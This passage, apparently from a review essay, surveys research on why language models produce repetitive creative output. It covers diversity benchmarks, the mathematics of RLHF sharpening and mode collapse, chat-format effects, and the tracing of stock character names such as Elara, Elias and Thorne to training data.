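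Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had already conceded in their paper that the picture of rivers and weavers may be too simple, and that embeddings may miss some kinds of creative variation. Part of their result has held up on newer models. In the reanalysis, the average similarity among one model's metaphors was 0.805, so the newer generation had not become visibly more varied. The two groups also disagree about remedies, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt raises measured diversity.

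Other evidence counts against the claim that different models converge, at least outside creative writing. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open models a traveller's profile and a list of 300 American airports, and asked how likely the traveller was to fly to each. Each model's favourites settled quickly over repeated requests, but the models disagreed about which airports those were. Even different sizes of Meta's Llama named the same five favourites in fewer than 13% of cases. The models had to state probabilities for a fixed list, and a model that simply answers may well draw from a different distribution than the one it states. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one model's default details will be every model's.

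### What people do with the same prompt

A proper test of whether models are too repetitive requires giving people and models the same prompt. This has become harder to arrange. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants on three prompts, but did not use the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *NoveltyBench* by answering 100 open prompts themselves, with eight people answering each prompt. For four of the prompts, the paper prints the eight human answers and five of GPT-4o's.

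| Prompt | Eight people | GPT-4o, five times |
|---|---|---|
| A name for a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains | Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte, Greg | Silver Mist (3), Luna Cascade, Luna Mist |
| One winner of the Fields Medal | Maryam Mirzakhani (2), six others | Maryam Mirzakhani (4), Terence Tao |
| Roll a make-believe 20-sided die | 7, 9, 13, 17, 18, 19, 20, 20 | 13, 14, 15, 17, 17 |
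| The best car to get in 2023 | eight different cars | Toyota RAV4 Hybrid (5) |

For the medallists, the collision probability is 0.04 among the people and 0.6 for GPT-4o. People also have default answers, since Mirzakhani was their most common choice as well as GPT-4o's. When asked for a die roll, five of the eight people gave 17 or higher, which eight rolls of a fair die would match about one time in a hundred. But none of their habits is as strong as GPT-4o's tendency to choose the RAV4, and no two of them gave the horse the same name. Nobody asked them to name a software developer, so we can't tell from these data how often human writers would choose Marcus Chen.

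The paper scores whole answers by sorting them into groups that are equivalent for the user. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 71% or 79% of the time (both figures appear in the paper). By this measure, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers in ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The eight people's answers were more varied than those of most models, and the general population would probably vary more, since all eight worked or studied at one university. The most varied model, the very small Llama 3.2-1B, gave 6.7 different answers in ten but ranked in the bottom half of the models when answer quality was also counted.

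Under this definition, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same story. A developer could therefore stop a model from overusing the name Marcus Chen without changing its NoveltyBench score for fiction. A model could also write different stories and call every hero Marcus, so name counts and story diversity have to be measured separately.

The comparison also sets one model asked repeatedly against several people asked once. As Zhang and colleagues point out, one person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably give the same answer every time. The variety in the human column comes from asking eight people. A group is a fair standard for a system that answers millions of strangers, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o is more repetitive than an individual person.

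Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, made a larger comparison with newer models. They had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors, some with an AI assistant and some without. They also built a simulated writer for each participant from details such as age, education and first language, and gave it the same tasks. They scored each metaphor by its similarity to the average of the others on that topic, so the scores are not on the same scale as the pairwise figures above.

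Native speakers writing without AI scored 0.42 and non-native speakers 0.40, where a higher score means a more uniform set of texts. Writers who took their ideas from an AI scored about 0.45. Every simulated group was more uniform than the human groups. The least uniform simulated group, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with some of the simulated writers working in their native languages, scored 0.53. GPT-4o mini came closer to human diversity at very high temperature, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

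In this experiment, some writers thought up their own metaphors and let the AI help only with the accompanying explanation. Their metaphors were about as varied as those of people who worked alone, but similarity rose clearly when the explanations were included in the comparison. This bears on the Hivemind dispute because it shows that a model's house style can make answers look alike even when the ideas come from different people, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected but could not test.

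The opposite can also happen, when people agree on content but word it differently. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.54, and the people's 0.35. Yet the people concentrated on fewer themes. Nearly 30% of them wanted their data deleted, a request that appeared in 11% of the model answers. The median human answer had 12 words and made one point, while the median model answer had 31 words and made four. If every answer lists four points from the same small set, the answers will be very similar, and some of the gap in similarity may come from length alone.

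*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that, as with metaphors, human-written stories were consistently less similar to each other than stories from any one model, across model families and sizes. People also vary more when answers are chosen from a fixed list, where writing style can't affect the result. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) asked models to answer as members of different cultures and found a higher effective number of responses among real people for every culture and every category of emotion. The models' answers correlated at 0.72 with each other on average, but only at 0.47 with the people's.

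## Why preference tuning narrows what a model says

Preference tuning rewards a model for answers that raters like. If raters don't care whether a character is called Marcus or David, training seems to have no reason to favour either name, and so should not make the model repetitive. This reasoning holds only under some conditions, which can be derived from the mathematics of the training objective.

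### What the training maximises

In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, first learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer y a number r(y), and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer y1 to answer y2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y1) − r(y2)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

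Training then pushes the main model towards answers with high rewards. With no restraint it could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy made just before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and large when the new model favours answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. Training tries to maximise

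Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. To find the best π, put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of −β:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to one. Call its total Z and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the same derivation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from the raters' choices without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

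The ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a reference model asked for a name gives four candidates probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and all four earn the same reward. The multiplier is then the same for each, so the rescaling cancels it and the tuned model keeps the original probabilities. If raters have no preference among the answers, the ideal tuned model is therefore no narrower than the reference model.

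### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters are not indifferent. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. Typicality bias is the corresponding tendency in raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. Using a base model's probabilities as a stand-in for familiarity, the paper writes the reward as

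r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper's version has a further noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels.) Putting this reward into the optimum turns exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) into π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

If the answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels and leaves the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one. A temperature below 1 does the same thing to the probabilities of single tokens. For the four names, with the paper's estimate of 0.57 for α, the result depends heavily on β:

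| | Reference model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1 | 1.57 | 6.7 |
| First name | 40% | 48% | 87% |
| Second name | 30% | 31% | 13% |
| Third name | 20% | 16% | 0.8% |
| Fourth name | 10% | 5% | 0.008% |
| Collision probability | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

At β = 0.1, the fourth name appears only about once in 12,500 requests, although it is as good as the others. An exponent of 6.7 is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.15.

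The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The answer rated more helpful tended to be the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. They estimated α at 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and at 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose from about 41% to 59% as its relative probability went from one standard deviation below the average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

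However, one of two equally correct answers may be clearer or better organised, and a helpfulness rating should reflect that. If clear writing is also more probable, part of α measures clarity. Length could have a similar effect, since the comparison of matched pairs used no predictor other than probability. In a wider check on four preference datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But that check did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

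A more serious problem with putting 0.57 into the formula is that the theory's reward depends on the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the paper fitted α to the average per token. For an answer of n tokens, the average is n times smaller than the total, so if raters respond to the average, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). At β = 0.1, the exponent is still 6.7 if the entire answer is a one-token name. For a name inside a 200-token story, it is only 1.03, and the leading name would rise from 40% to 40.4%. Raising it to 71% would require a β of 0.001.

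The dramatic figures in the table therefore fit a prompt like Voss's, which asked for the name alone, and even there they apply an estimate from longer answers to single words. There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer familiar text, but it is much less clear whether that preference is strong enough to fill stories with stock names.

### Collapse without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about raters' tastes. They compare two answers under the optimum, where Z cancels:

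log(π*(y1) / π*(y2)) = log(π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2)) + (r(y1) − r(y2)) / β.

Dividing by a small β magnifies any difference in reward, and the exponential magnifies it again. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at a β of 0.001, which the paper calls commonly used, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

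A reward model scores every answer with a decimal number, so exact ties must be rare even when people see no difference. Suppose it scores the second of the four names 0.1 above the rest. A rater whose preferences matched those scores would choose that name over a rival only 52.5% of the time. Yet tuning would raise the name's share of answers from 30% to 54% at β = 0.1, and to 99.99% at β = 0.01.

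Typicality bias promotes answers the reference model already favours, while an accidental quirk of the reward model can promote any answer the reference model sometimes gives. Both accounts can be true, since typicality bias is one of many sources of reward gaps.

GX-Chen and colleagues also count equal rewards as a route to collapse, because a rare answer then never catches up with a common one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* states in its ICLR 2026 abstract that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse". This is too strong for equal rewards, because the formula then only preserves an existing imbalance, as it did for the four names.

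In practice, training may narrow a model more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which had been more likely at the start. The optimum would have kept the starting ratio, so the training narrowed the model too far unless that ratio was already extreme. This is likely due to feedback, because a number that comes up more often by chance in one round collects more reward, which makes it more likely to come up in the next. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise attributes such narrowing to maximising average reward, and treats weak penalties and too little exploration as only a partial explanation.

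A more realistic experiment in the same paper showed a much smaller effect. GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real chat requests with a reward model as the judge. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard method and to 3.88 with another, which is within the margin of error. Variety in meaning fell by about an eighth. So the objective permits a severe collapse, but its extent depends on β, the rewards and the length of training.

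### The effect of the chat format

The software around an assistant normally wraps each request in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself matters by giving five tuned models the same tasks with the full template and as plain text, leaving the weights unchanged.

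The plain prompt produced more varied answers than the template in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 story-completion comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama 3 8B's answers doubled, from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 with the plain prompt. When the researchers asked for 1,024 random news items, the plain prompt produced items about sport, health and politics, while the template produced mostly science news.

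Replacing the official markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Plain-text labels for the user and assistant helped more, but the answers were still less varied than with no labels. Anything resembling a chat seems to trigger the behaviour learned in post-training, while without such a cue the model acts more like a base model continuing a document. This isn't specific to preference tuning, because one of the five models, a version of Tülu 3, had only been through imitation training. Yun and colleagues also found that response quality depends mainly on using the same format as in training, so some of the additional answers may be worse.

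Other changes of format make less difference. Karouzos and colleagues took the Think version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and made it answer directly. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, and the answers became slightly more varied only on stories and one set of instructions.

### Where in training the variety disappears

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions.

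Several developers have since released copies of their models from after each training stage, which lets researchers see at which stage the loss occurs. Zhang and colleagues had Tülu 3 70B continue poems. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) collected 1,389 very short stories from two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how surprising each story was, per token, to the other family's base model. The table shows what remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

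| Model and measure | After imitation | After preference tuning | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, variety of meaning in poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 46% | 24% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, variety of meaning over 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, same measure (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo-2 7B, surprise per token in stories (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | 91% | 93% | 92% |
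| Zephyr 7B, same measure (Nik Khah and Bahreini) | 75% | 76% | – |

In every row, the largest loss of variety comes from imitation, before any preference tuning, so biased raters can't be the direct cause of that loss. Preference tuning still matters for some models. It roughly halved the remaining variety in Tülu's poems and took another 23 points from Olmo 3 Instruct. By contrast, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Liu in which imitation preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

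How much diversity a model loses seems to depend largely on whose writing it imitates. Olmo 3 Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 Instruct started from that narrowed model and then trained on a broader mixture, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. But Skobelev and colleagues found that imitation can also leave a model too varied.

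Even when a model loses variety during imitation, preference tuning may be part of the cause. GPT-4, which supplied some of Instruct's examples, had itself gone through preference tuning, so a model that copies its answers may inherit a narrowness that raters helped to create.

The story measurements also test typicality bias more directly. If preference tuning mainly sharpened the reference distribution, stories should become more predictable to an outside base model at that stage. In both families, they became very slightly less predictable. Yet they kept becoming more predictable to the family's own final model, relative to its base model. Preference tuning was moving the stories towards a house style that was no more typical under an unrelated base model.

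Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested the models as judges, which matters because developers often use models in place of human raters. Each model judged 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, and the analysis controlled for length. An α of 0.57 implies that a story one nat per token more predictable (a nat is about 1.44 bits) should win about 64% of the time, 14 points above chance. The OLMo-2 judges favoured the more predictable story by 5 to 7 points per nat, while the Zephyr judges favoured the less predictable one by 2 to 8. Most of these estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and there were only ten story prompts. Still, small models used as judges do not appear to share the bias consistently, and training barely changed their preferences.

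### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer might have lost its knowledge of the others, or it might still have that knowledge but fail to use it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. In 200 separate requests at temperature 1.0, they told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70% and 30%.

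Across seven such targets, GPT-4o chose one option in more than 94% of calls. Swapping the two percentages made it choose B instead, so the instructions did affect its choice. When the target put half the probability on each end of a five-point scale, it correctly avoided the three middle options but always chose the same end.

Jang and colleagues measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Over five targets, the average was 0.52 when GPT-4o sampled from the distribution and 0.03 when it described the distribution. Naming the bias in the prompt, giving examples or requesting step-by-step reasoning never brought the sampling figure below 0.43. Changing the temperature could not help much, because on some targets the top score was so far ahead that a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about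 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

A second test is more informative than the first, where the prompt contained the answer and so made describing easy. The researchers took 100 questions from Pew surveys of American opinion and compared two ways of predicting the results. Asking GPT-4o directly for the percentages was far from perfect, but clearly better than pooling the answers of 100 simulated respondents. The direct estimates were at a distance of 0.22 from the real responses, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers.

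The theory of sharpening is consistent with this gap. A description counts as one answer, so a model can return the same description every time and still list many options in it. Verbalized sampling, the remedy named in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper, relies on this. GPT-4o may therefore be able to list other names for a software developer even if it keeps producing Marcus Chen when asked for one.

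The training stages of GPT-4o are private, so Jang and colleagues looked for the cause in open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned one. It rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention imitation but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that method can't be the only cause. In OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after imitation, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after the final reinforcement learning.

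The researchers also gradually added the weight changes from tuning to a base model while keeping the prompt the same. Sampling grew worse as they added more, so the chat format can't explain the whole effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of further tokens, mostly code rather than instructions, sampled about as well as its base model, which suggests that instruction training in particular causes the decline.

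The paper's title overstates the result. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target, closer than its base model did. Post-training worsened a weakness already present in the base models, all three of which failed on both five-option targets.

### Testing the theory on Elara

To show how repetitive the output of ordinary prompting is, *Verbalized Sampling* prints three stories that begin with "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind.

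Sharpening can explain why three stories share a plot, if the base model already produced that plot more often than others. A rare name such as Elara is harder to explain. Suppose a reference model gives Emma a probability of 0.6%, her share in the American register, and Elara 0.01%. Emma is then 60 times as likely as Elara, and with the exponent of 6.7 from the earlier example, that ratio would grow to about 800 billion to one. Typicality bias should therefore eliminate a rare name, and do so faster the more strongly it acts.

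Other names fit the theory no better, at least if registers are a guide to the reference model. María leads the Spanish register by a wide margin, so it should dominate the Spanish stories, but it is not among their five most common names. In French, Léo and Gabriel are almost equally popular with parents, so sharpening should lift both, yet Léo is the most common character name and Gabriel is not in the top five. However, fiction has its own naming habits, and a base model's probabilities for a story may differ greatly from a register. Settling the question would require measuring those probabilities directly.

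GX-Chen and colleagues' formula can more easily account for Elara. At β = 0.1, Elara becomes as likely as Emma if its reward is higher by 0.1 × log 60, or 0.41, which is equivalent to raters choosing Elara over Emma 60% of the time. At β = 0.01, they would need to choose it only 51% of the time. A slight preference for literary-sounding names could be enough, but that is the opposite of typicality bias.

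Elara might also have become common before preference tuning began. The reference model in the penalty is usually the imitation-tuned copy, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity with a base model. Writing the two separately gives

π*(y) ∝ π_imitation(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β)

for equally useful answers. If the imitation examples are full of Elaras, the first factor is large from the start. The second factor still counts against a name that is rare in ordinary text, unless the raters are themselves models that have grown used to it. For the lighthouse keeper Elias, at least, there is evidence of such a source: Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced him to stories in one open model's post-training data.

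## Tracing particular names to the training data

Sharpening can explain why a model comes to favor one name over others, but not why that name is Elias or Elara. Finding out requires searching the model's training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) could do this for Olmo 3 in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* because its developers publish that data.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno began by collecting 20,000 stories in April 2026. They sent each of five bare requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times to each of four models. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and a seven-billion-parameter Olmo that reasons before it answers. All four are small, which kept the cost to $180, but the researchers report that large and small models from the same family write similar stories.

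They had another model, GPT-5.4-nano, pick out the first names, places and professions in each story. They kept the words that at least two of the four models used, ranked them by count within each category, and looked for the point where the counts fell sharply. Eleven words ranked above that point: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the place "lighthouse", and the professions keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

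At least one of the eleven appears in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse features in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1%, Elias in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. "Lighthouse", "keeper" and "Elias" occur in some combination in 66.6%. Dellinger misreported this last figure as showing that Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two thirds of the stories, when only about a quarter mention Elias at all.

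The paper also gives rates per million words, which rank the names differently. Mara appears in fewer stories than Elias but has 5,200 uses per million words, compared with 2,428 for Elias. Stories that contain Mara use the name about 20 times on average, compared with about 6 for Elias. Mara also appears mainly in GPT's stories, which were long enough to make up about half of all the words, judging by the rates for each model.

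| Uses per million words | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The abstract reports "little difference between models", which is true of the eleven words as a set, but each name appears mostly in one model's stories. Claude, for example, gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" and almost never named anyone Elias. Any common origin therefore has to explain why the models share a setting but mostly use different names.

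### The search through Olmo's data

Human fiction does not seem to explain why the models use the eleven words so often. In 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021, "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words. The generated stories use it about 900 times as often. Among 272,600 amateur stories that people posted to a Reddit forum for writing prompts, 50 contain "Elias" and 3 contain "Elara".

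Hamilton and Mimno then examined the web text from Olmo 3's first training stage. They trained a classifier to separate fiction from other writing and ran it on both this text and the post-training data. In a test on 400 passages, about three quarters of those it labelled as fiction were fiction. The table compares the results with Olmo's own stories, because Olmo is the only one of the four models with public training data.

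| Uses per million words | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The post-training data looks like the nearest source of the names. Elara is 90 times as frequent in its fiction as in web fiction. Elara is also the most common of the names, and Mara the least common, in both the post-training fiction and Olmo's writing, while the reverse is true in web fiction. The paper pools all four models when it compares them with the data, which hides this pattern.

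The gaps between the names also widen in a fairly regular way. Elara is 2.05 times as frequent as Elias in the post-training fiction and 7.4 times as frequent in Olmo's stories. The ratio of Elias to Mara rises from 2.4 to 10.5. This is roughly what sharpening would produce, since raising the ratios in the data to the power of 2.7 would give 6.9 and 11. Three names are too few to establish a rule, and the figures count how often each name appears, not how many characters have it.

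Sharpening doesn't explain how often "lighthouse" appears in Olmo's stories. It can widen the gap between two words' frequencies but never reverses their order. "Mayor" is nearly three times as frequent as "lighthouse" in the post-training fiction, yet "lighthouse" is seven times as frequent as "mayor" in Olmo's stories.

The requests in the training data may be part of the explanation. Three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and datasets derived from it. The dominant topics Hamilton and Mimno found in the post-training stories include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, for which users presumably specified the characters. A model told only "Write a story" may draw mainly on what it learned from similarly open requests. If lighthouses are common in the answers to those requests, their rarity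 in the data as a whole hardly matters. The paper doesn't count the stories by type of request.

### What 3,053 stories can explain

Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from 3.0% in the imitation data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of examples disproportionately influence what the model writes.

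They call these "lighthouse" stories, but a story with a mayor or a baker also counts. Based on the summed counts for the Reddit forum, at most 1.4% of its human-written stories contain one of the eleven words. The share in the imitation data is somewhat higher, at 3.0%. The later stages have much higher shares but far fewer stories, with 548 in the preference data and 370 in the reinforcement learning data, compared with 2,092 in the imitation data.

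The rise also does not show that preference tuning promotes the names, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each pair. If the rejected stories contain as many Elaras, the pairs do not train the model to favour the name. In reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it generates itself, so any stories stored in that dataset may have even less direct influence.

No one has retrained Olmo without the 3,053 stories to see whether it stops writing about lighthouses. Even the counts are unavailable for Claude, Gemini and GPT. The abstract describes the preference data as likely used by all current models, but that is a guess about private datasets.

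The paper also speculates about a mechanism. Many of the post-training stories involve copyrighted characters or adult content, and Olmo 3 does not usually write inappropriate material. If alignment training steers the model away from such stories, it could make the remaining harmless ones more likely. This could explain why fan fiction disappears from the model's output. But the data also contains harmless stories without lighthouses, so something else would have to explain why the model favours the ones with them.

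An anonymous web investigation, *Elias & Clara*, offers slight support. When it asked models to name the lead of a literary love story, they mostly answered with famous characters such as Romeo and Elizabeth. When it asked for a new love story, Elias appeared in 30% of the results. The models evidently keep famous characters out of original fiction, but most human novelists do the same, so safety training isn't needed to explain it.

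### Science fiction, games and the sound of names

Hamilton and Mimno searched only for first names, so they have no counts for the surnames Thorne and Voss. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) summarises Guillaume Laforge's explanation for Thorne, which he attributed to science fiction that is overrepresented in training data. Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions in collections on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets.

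If this is the cause, Thorne should already be common when a base model writes science fiction, and much rarer in other genres. Brzozowski and Chung gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of 30 prompts asking for an invented expert, in fields from ancient history to oncology, and the name Aris Thorne appeared in 93% of the answers. Wherever the name started, it has spread well beyond science fiction. It would also help to know the dates of those book descriptions, because if a chatbot wrote them after 2022, they are a result of the habit and can't be its origin.

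In a 2025 newsletter, the journalist Max Read pointed to online games as a source of the name Elara Voss. *World of Warcraft* has a character called Lilian Voss, *Star Wars: The Old Republic* has an Elara Dorne, and people have written an enormous amount about both games online. He found no character called Elara Voss in any book published before 2023, so models probably assembled the name from parts.

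The lists that Jochen Voss collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5 show this kind of recombination. Of the six protagonists called Elara, three are surnamed Voss, two Chen and one Moss. Most of the characters surnamed Voss are called Kira or Elena, and none of the 900 characters is called Lilian.

Read also cites analyses of Google's Gemma in which a component that responds to text about *World of Warcraft* is closely linked to character names and fantasy. This makes game text a plausible influence on how Gemma names people, but it doesn't show that the surname Voss comes from the character Lilian Voss. A better test would be to switch that component off and check whether Voss becomes rarer. For Olmo, game wikis are unlikely to be the main source of Elara, which appears only 0.7 times per million words in the web data.

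Laura Wattenberg, who writes about naming trends, chose Elara as the 2025 Name of the Year because it was extremely rare among people but a "smash hit" in generated text, according to VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI*. Her explanation is based on sound, and *Elias & Clara* quotes her describing the names people now like as "fluid and sinuous, with no bumps, stops or hisses".

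A general taste for such names should make many of them common, and Hamilton and Mimno's stories do contain many characters called Clara, Lila and Mira. The taste for Elara predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. According to Nameberry's *Elara* page, American parents gave the name to 32 girls in 2015 and 175 in 2018. But a general taste doesn't explain why the fourth most common name in the stories is Marcus, which has both a stop (the "c") and a hiss (the "s"), or why Gemini repeatedly uses Elias while GPT uses Mara.

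A researcher could test the influence of a name's sound by putting different names into the same story and asking people, or a reward model, to rate the versions. Even a slight preference might be enough, as the earlier comparison of Elara with Emma showed.

### Names passed from model to model

Cole (2026), in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, quotes an email in which Hamilton emphasizes inheritance much more than the paper does. According to the email, GPT-3.5 wrote lighthouse stories for WildChat's users, other models learned from WildChat, and developers then used those models to write more training data. Hamilton compares the process to a virus.

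The email mentions that 166 of WildChat's million conversations contain the name Elias. That is about 0.017%, almost the same as the share of Reddit stories with an Elias. Many of the conversations aren't stories, so GPT-3.5 may still have used the name more than people do, but the number alone doesn't establish that. WildChat could be an early source of the habit, but in Olmo's data only 2.6% of the stories derived from it contain one of the eleven words, compared with 20.4% in a set of tasks that impose several constraints at once.

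In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that a name can pass from one model to another. They examined models that other researchers had finetuned on documents written by Claude. The documents presented false facts about five unrelated subjects, such as cake baking and the chemistry of Roman concrete. Claude also filled them with invented experts, one of whom, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, reappeared in different professions.

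To see what the tuning had added, Brzozowski and colleagues compared each tuned model with its earlier self. They left out the chat template, began the text with nothing or with a single word such as "The", and drew each token x from

log p(x) = (1 + β) log p_after(x) − β log p_before(x) + constant,

where p_after and p_before are the probabilities after and before tuning, and β was 1. Suppose tuning raised one token from 1% to 10% and left another at 30%. The tuned model on its own would choose the first token a third as often as the second, but under this formula it becomes more than three times as likely. (A further rule excludes tokens that the tuned model considers very improbable.)

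They did this with four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and generated 50 texts per model on each subject.

| Subject of the false facts | Training documents naming Elena Rodriguez | Generated texts naming her |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of a drug | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote on abortion in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
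| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

Like the name, the figure 47% was a default detail. It appeared in generated texts about the drug, the code comments and the concrete, though there is no reason for the same statistic to apply to all three.

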